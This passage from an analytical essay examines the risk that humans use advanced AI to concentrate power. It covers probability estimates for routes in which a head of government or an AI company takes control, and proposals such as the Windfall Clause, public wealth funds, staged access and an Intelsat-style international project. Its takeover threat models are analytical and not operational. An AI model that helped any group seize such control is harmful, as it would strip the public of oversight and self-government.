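Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already control the army, police and courts, so the main obstacle would be other countries. That still looks difficult for China, which is short of chips and would have to dominate several countries with nuclear weapons. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, and today's chip shortage is weak evidence of China's position in 2060.

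In the other large route, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The company can supply AI that obeys orders, while the head of government has legal authority and can stop officials from investigating the company. A leader might also need only one willing company. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal shows how quickly a government can find another supplier, though it was nothing like a plot.

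Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus attributes this lower figure mainly to the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports this explanation.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that this protection could weaken. As AI makes attacks faster and harder to detect, the police, financial auditors and armed forces will need AI to defend against them. Eventually every country's military could depend completely on AI. Today a government can choose between several companies whose models are only a few months apart. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, the government might need that company's AI to defend the country, and perhaps to investigate the company itself.

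The 8% therefore seems to depend heavily on how large the leading company's advantage becomes. It may be too high if the present gaps last, but it could be much too low if one company gets years ahead while its government is slow to notice.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The Delphi panel also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, the median score for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly. Members of the public who are affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3. One participant argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace the blame.

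This division of labour makes sense for an unsafe product. An aircraft manufacturer and a regulator should prevent crashes, because passengers can't inspect the engines. It works less well for concentrated power, because developers and governments are also most likely to gain that power. In nonplus's estimate, an alliance between developers and governments is one of the two largest routes to it. Saeri and colleagues worry about a milder version, in which companies under competitive pressure may press for weaker rules, so that both safeguards fail together.

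The ratings also don't show who experts think should control advanced AI, because a single score combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who helps cause the harm. An expert could give developers a 5 for thinking they should address the problem or for thinking they cause it. Who should control the technology is also partly a question of values, and expertise in AI gives no one a special right to answer it for everyone else.

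### Why the estimates differ so much

Other writers rank the danger higher than the Delphi panel did. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, writes that OpenAI's Strategic Futures team started from the idea that concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of long-run risk, but he gives no probability. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that present trends lead to stable autocracy by default above 50%. It uses a simulation in which the time to prevent this runs out around 2027, and its author expects the argument to be wrong in places. This is weak evidence about the future, but it shows how much thoughtful guesses can differ.

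| Source | What would have to happen | Period or conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralization causes catastrophic harm | By late 2030, without new precautions | 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same | By late 2030, with practical precautions | 11% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | If superintelligence arrives this century and obeys | 23% |
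| nonplus | The same, led only by the head of a company | The same | 8% |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | Where present trends lead by default | over 50% |

The rows can't be averaged, because each describes a different event. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the example of a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. The Delphi panel could have counted that as a catastrophe, but it would count towards the 23% only if the developer's owners could also decide what happened to everyone else. A committee of 30 people who ruled the world forever wouldn't count towards the 23% either, though most of their subjects would see little difference between that and an outcome that did count.

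### How far to trust them

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few dozen people study this risk closely. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* finds that most of the work comes from Forethought and two smaller groups. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, and Forethought has published both Davidson's work on growth and the 23% estimate. If several of these people give similar numbers, that may be partly because they have read each other's arguments.

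People tend to work on dangers they already think are serious. Saeri and colleagues point out that volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America. They also cite research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting ordinary events. In earlier tournaments, forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, so the definition could explain most of the gap.

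Forecasters with a good record on ordinary events might not do as well on AI. I. J. Good predicted far too early a date for an ultraintelligent machine, while Anthropic expected rivals to take slightly longer than they did to match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. These errors ran in opposite directions, so we can't correct new forecasts by making them all earlier or all later.

We could at least check those two forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 23% chance, about 23 should happen, and if 60 happen, the estimates were too low. But we will see only one outcome for whether a small group takes control of humanity, and either outcome would be compatible with 23%.

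The Delphi experts also answered before most of the events of 2026, so they hadn't seen the government withdraw Fable 5 or companies hold back their best models. In their two scenarios, governments either did nothing new or made sensible efforts to reduce the risks. Neither scenario included a government deciding in private which companies may use a model. That might reduce the danger from a company but increase the danger from a president.

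One person's ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages. Even if nonplus's figures were all double what they should be, heads of government would still account for most of the risk. Observers can also check parts of the routes long before anyone takes over. An autocracy overtaking the democracies would look less likely if China still had far fewer chips and slightly worse models in 2035. If one company supplied most of the American military's AI while a president was weakening the courts, the alliance between them would look much more likely.

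## Proposals for sharing control and income

The owner of a transformative model could share its income, its use, or decisions about it, and could share any one of these while keeping the others. The US government owns nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board, as Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as closing a plant but isn't equity, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. People who use the free version of ChatGPT can use an OpenAI model but get no share of the profits and no vote on decisions.

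*Democratising AI* (2023) explains that people who want to "democratise" AI can mean any of these, so a company can promise it and still keep much of the control or income. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and says that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone. OpenAI already gives wide access, but the principles don't describe a process for including anyone else in those decisions.

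### The Windfall Clause

A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises, before it has a serious prospect of earning enormous profits, to give away part of any it later earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests brackets like those of an income tax, but based on the company's profits as a share of world output. In its example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

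| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share given away | Profit in this bracket | Amount given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would give away $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Today the clause would cost even the most profitable companies very little. Nvidia, which makes about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, or roughly 0.2% of world output, would owe about $1.4 billion.

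A dominant company could stay dominant under the clause. If its profits reached half of world output, it would give away about 44% of them and keep profits equal to 28% of world output, which is more than the United States produces. It would also continue to make every decision about the model.

O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the promise has a low expected cost. They put it at about $650 million in today's terms for a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. Their assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, but a leading AI company could afford either. The low expected cost should also protect directors if shareholders sue, since American courts judge a corporate gift by how it looked when the directors approved it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that seemed reasonable then, and he later made more than $5.3 billion by exercising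 them.

This argument gets weaker as the windfall gets more likely. A company that thought it had an even chance of making such profits within a few years would be promising something worth roughly $1 trillion, and its shareholders might well sue. The best time to sign was probably when the paper came out. No leading developer appears to have signed.

Governments could tax the profits instead of relying on a windfall clause, and voters could decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a windfall clause needs only a company's agreement, and the money could go to people in other countries, who can't vote for an American tax.

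They also worry that companies would evade the clause, for example through clever accounting. Even an honest company might owe nothing for years, because it could spend all its income on research and computing power and so report no profit.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

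In October 2025 OpenAI replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. In exchange, the non-profit got its present 26% stake and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The non-profit kept formal control over decisions but gave up its claim to nearly all of the most extreme profits.

Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its 26% stake would now bring it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now receive $260 billion. The change leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much worse off if payouts far exceed the caps, which is the case OpenAI designed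 them for.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, quotes an early message in which Altman suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits long before it had any extreme profits to share, when it needed a great deal of money from investors who preferred ordinary shares. Competition can therefore lead a company to break such a promise even before it has a windfall it might want to keep.

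### Public funds and government stakes

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and would give every American a stake in the growth. By early June, senior government officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about handing over shares voluntarily. Thubron notes that Anthropic reportedly took no part. OpenAI then offered the government 5% of itself, and Altman said that Google, Meta and Anthropic should each give the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. According to SAN, the talks were still at an early stage in July, none of the other companies had said whether they would join, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

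*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill he introduced on 18 June. The bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and make companies such as Google separate their AI businesses from the rest. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill had no official cosponsors on the day he introduced it, according to Fortune (2026).

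These plans would pay people very different amounts. Sanders expects the fund to start with $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. If the same companies gave 5% of their stock instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone, worth nearly $43 billion in July, would pay each person about $6 a year. None of these payments would replace a lost salary, but they would grow with the companies' value. If AI did most of the world's work, a 50% stake in these companies could be worth many times $7 trillion.

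Of these plans, only Sanders's would share decisions as well as income, and it might share less control than it seems to. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Unless the tax also applied to that share, half of the remaining stock would carry at most a quarter of the votes. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who is not the senator, share the bill's aims but think there are better ways to achieve them (Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*).

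The Trump administration has arranged or announced stakes in 41 companies without setting up a fund, mostly in minerals, chips and nuclear energy, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Only 15 of the deals had fully closed by late November, and 22 were still announcements (Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*). Trump has reportedly raised the idea of adding Nvidia. He said on 23 November that he would have loved a stake but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

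Critics of state ownership object that it combines economic and political power. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with money on one of the teams. If the Pentagon owned part of an AI supplier, officials would have a reason to buy its model even if a competitor's was better. A president who could vote the government's shares might use them to get the obedient AI that Davidson worries about, without having to persuade the company's founders.

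Non-voting shares would answer part of this objection, and Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals to pay citizens from AI profits in that way. Officials still couldn't be neutral about the profits, because a government that sent every voter a cheque from AI companies would find it hard to pass a safety law that made the cheque smaller.

Keeping the government from owning shares doesn't keep politics out of companies either. CBS News reports that the White House played a large part in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, only weeks after he resigned and the board ruled out his return. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time, although Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth.

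### Open weights or staged access

Publishing a model's weights shares its use more completely than selling access does, because nobody can later raise the price or switch the model off. This matters most to countries without a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers how willing governments might be to withdraw frontier AI from countries that depend on it, and in June the United States withdrew Fable 5 from such countries. Independent researchers can also inspect an open-weight model for hidden loyalties, and hosting companies compete to run it cheaply. Users can change how their own copy behaves, which gives them some control over decisions, but they get no share of the developer's earnings.

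The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can reverse it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that weights, unlike the ability to build a nuclear weapon, can spread worldwide within hours. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from Axios, reports that safety advocates have long worried that people will customise downloaded models until few safeguards remain.

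Altman now thinks OpenAI was too cautious in 2019, when it was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know how they would affect society. But GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent page, so its harmless release is little evidence about the risks of releasing GLM-5.3, which can build a complete cyberattack, or a model that could help someone design a disease.

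Under staged access, a developer gives a model to defenders first, then sells it to the public with safeguards, and might publish the weights last. The developer can learn from early users and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment" and releases each level of ability so that society can adapt before the next.

How long each stage should last depends on how quickly people can build defences. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so a few months' head start helps a lot, even though Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Vaccines take much longer to develop, test and distribute. A delay of four months, about the usual lag of open-weight models, might be reasonable for hacking tools but nearly useless against biological weapons. This favours rules that depend on what a model can do over a single rule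 for all weights.

Staged access also requires someone to decide who gets access first. In 2026 developers and American officials made that decision, mostly in private. A published rule could limit favouritism, for instance by giving access on the same day to every hospital and power company that met the same security standard.

The developer's own staff would normally still have the model before anyone else. Amodei has suggested that Congress could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day pause on its own. If a company sold the model during the pause, competitors could start using it for research at the same time, but if it kept the model in-house, the pause would only delay its private advantage. Ya Libnan reports that Congress had passed no such law by the beginning of December.

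### Who would make the decisions

A government can have some control over what an AI company does without owning it. Amodei suggested giving the government legal authority to block training or releases, which would work rather like the golden share in U.S. Steel. Other proposals go much further and would put the most advanced AI development under the control of one or more governments.

| Arrangement | Who would vote | Who would hold the weights | How members could leave |
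|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Citizens, indirectly, by electing the president and Congress | The government or its contractors | Companies couldn't, but a later government could sell the project |
| Allied partnership, modelled on the F-35 fighter | Governments, with the United States leading | Probably the United States | Partners could withdraw, and the United States could expel them |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | The founding members, each with an encrypted part | The draft treaty has no exit clause |

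The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs shouldn't control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view and observes that every revolution in communications technology brings calls for central control.

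*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a single project under the direct control of the US government could produce much the same result as nationalisation without the government taking over the companies. For example, Congress could ban frontier training anywhere else and pay the existing developers to work on the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a government may need to centralise development to keep its monopoly on force, because whoever had the best AI might otherwise become stronger than the state.

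That is a serious reason to keep power away from companies, but voters choose a president every four years and have no vote on what an AI does in between. Unless the law required Congress or the courts to approve the most important uses, nationalisation would give the technology to the head of government, who is already involved in most of the risk that nonplus estimates.

An allied project would add other governments that could object. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The model is the F-35 programme, which allies joined at one of three levels. Those that paid more got more of the technology, had more chances to bid for work and received their aircraft earlier.

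Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. A national project comes first on security, because one government can enforce strict rules. Private companies come first on feasibility because they already exist, while the allied project comes last on it. These rankings are Belfield's judgements. Adding them up would be misleading, because the other six qualities don't matter if nobody can set the project up.

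The F-35 programme also shows how little control junior partners may get. The United States refused to give them the aircraft's full source code, its closest equivalent to a model's weights, and in 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. An AI project could give partners more control. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, giving each a veto. The veto would cover only training, so the country with the finished weights might no longer need anyone's approval.

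### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how Intelsat shared control of a technology in which the United States was far ahead. The founding governments signed temporary agreements in 1964, two years after the United States committed to an international system, and the satellites reached every continent by 1969.

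Votes depended on how much each country would use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After a 60-day deadlock on certain subjects, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

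In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts this design and adds a draft treaty, but warns that many of the details are surely wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Investors could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would belong to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own.

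If the project made the $5 trillion in O'Keefe and colleagues' example and paid it all out, those countries would receive $500 billion, slightly more than a company would give away under the Windfall Clause. They would also get cheap access to AI and a promise that members wouldn't use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later or accept these terms, but either way it would have to stop its frontier training unless a US-led body approved it. China might well see the offer as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

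With a 52% share, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or setting the AI's goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States might meet the two-thirds requirement alone, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds. It would then need only five of its eight allies among the founders to agree.

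MacAskill wants to prevent the United States from taking over the half of the data centres that would be on its soil. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could put the parts together. All the founders' leaders would have access to switches to shut down the data centres.

The encryption would protect a stored model better than a running one, because the chips need decrypted weights to run the model. The switches would help protect a running model if the United States couldn't disable them first. But if any founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and so could anyone who hacked its switch.

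Leaving would be difficult. Members could withdraw from the original Intelsat, but a member that left this project would presumably lose its right to buy frontier chips. If it then trained its own frontier model, it would lose AI-related trade as well. The treaty's terms are at least temporary, since members would have to agree on permanent ones by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first.

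### Would one project be safer than several?

National, allied and international projects could all combine Western AGI development into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good. A single project would lose the competitors who could check its work. It would also face less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the president, who could give one project more attention than each of five.

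Supporters reply that good rules could replace competition. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But competing companies have to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as somebody enforced the rules. Forethought's note finds no existing plan nearly strong enough to stop a project from ignoring the rules once it had become extremely powerful.

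The main arguments for a single project are that it would reduce racing and improve security. A larger lead over China might also let the project slow down at the most dangerous moment. However, China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights, and regulation could reduce racing without merging the companies. In a later note, MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, partly because allies worried about their own position would insist on checks that a purely American project might lack.

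One careful project could be worth the political risk if several companies racing each other would probably lose control of their AI. But if the more likely disaster is people misusing AI that obeys them, several regulated developers look safer because they can check each other.

### Promises made before the windfall

Under almost all of these proposals, the leading AI project would promise now what it will do when it is much more powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how a fast intelligence explosion could let the first project decide what happens to the whole world. That project might publish the weights or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

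OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

That trigger may come soon. The open letter against the restructuring quotes Altman as saying that somebody would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was ahead and whether the rival's values were good enough, and it could easily decide that it was ahead itself. If it did keep the promise, two of the strongest developers would become one, which would reduce racing but concentrate power.

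Altman's principles of April 2026 don't repeat the charter's promise. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects to need to collaborate at times with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts. Euronews (2026) found that the principles put more weight than the charter on society adapting to each new level of AI. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the promise, but relying on it would be unwise.

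*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) provides some theoretical evidence that companies would keep such commitments. In its model of companies racing to build transformative AI, the companies often gained by joining a Windfall Clause, especially when the race was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. This result is encouraging, but it concerns companies that are still racing. A company that had already won would have less to gain from keeping its commitment and might be strong enough to ignore a court.

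Sharing ownership and control now is therefore safer than promising to share them later. A public fund that already owns shares in a company doesn't have to ask for a donation after the company succeeds, and an ally that holds part of an encryption key already has a say. Courts would still have to protect the shares, and the ally's part of the key would be worthless if the leader had secretly kept a complete copy. But to break these arrangements, the leader would have to take away something others already had, which people would probably notice sooner than a failure to share.

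The United States kept its main promise about Intelsat. In 1964 it agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, and in 1973 it accepted a 40% limit on its votes and began to give up management of the system. It had expected its technological lead to shrink, so it used its early advantage to get the system it wanted and gave up influence afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that a country that expected AI to increase its lead would have much less reason to accept such a bargain. Its allies would do better to ask for their votes while it still needs Dutch machines and Korean memory to make its chips.
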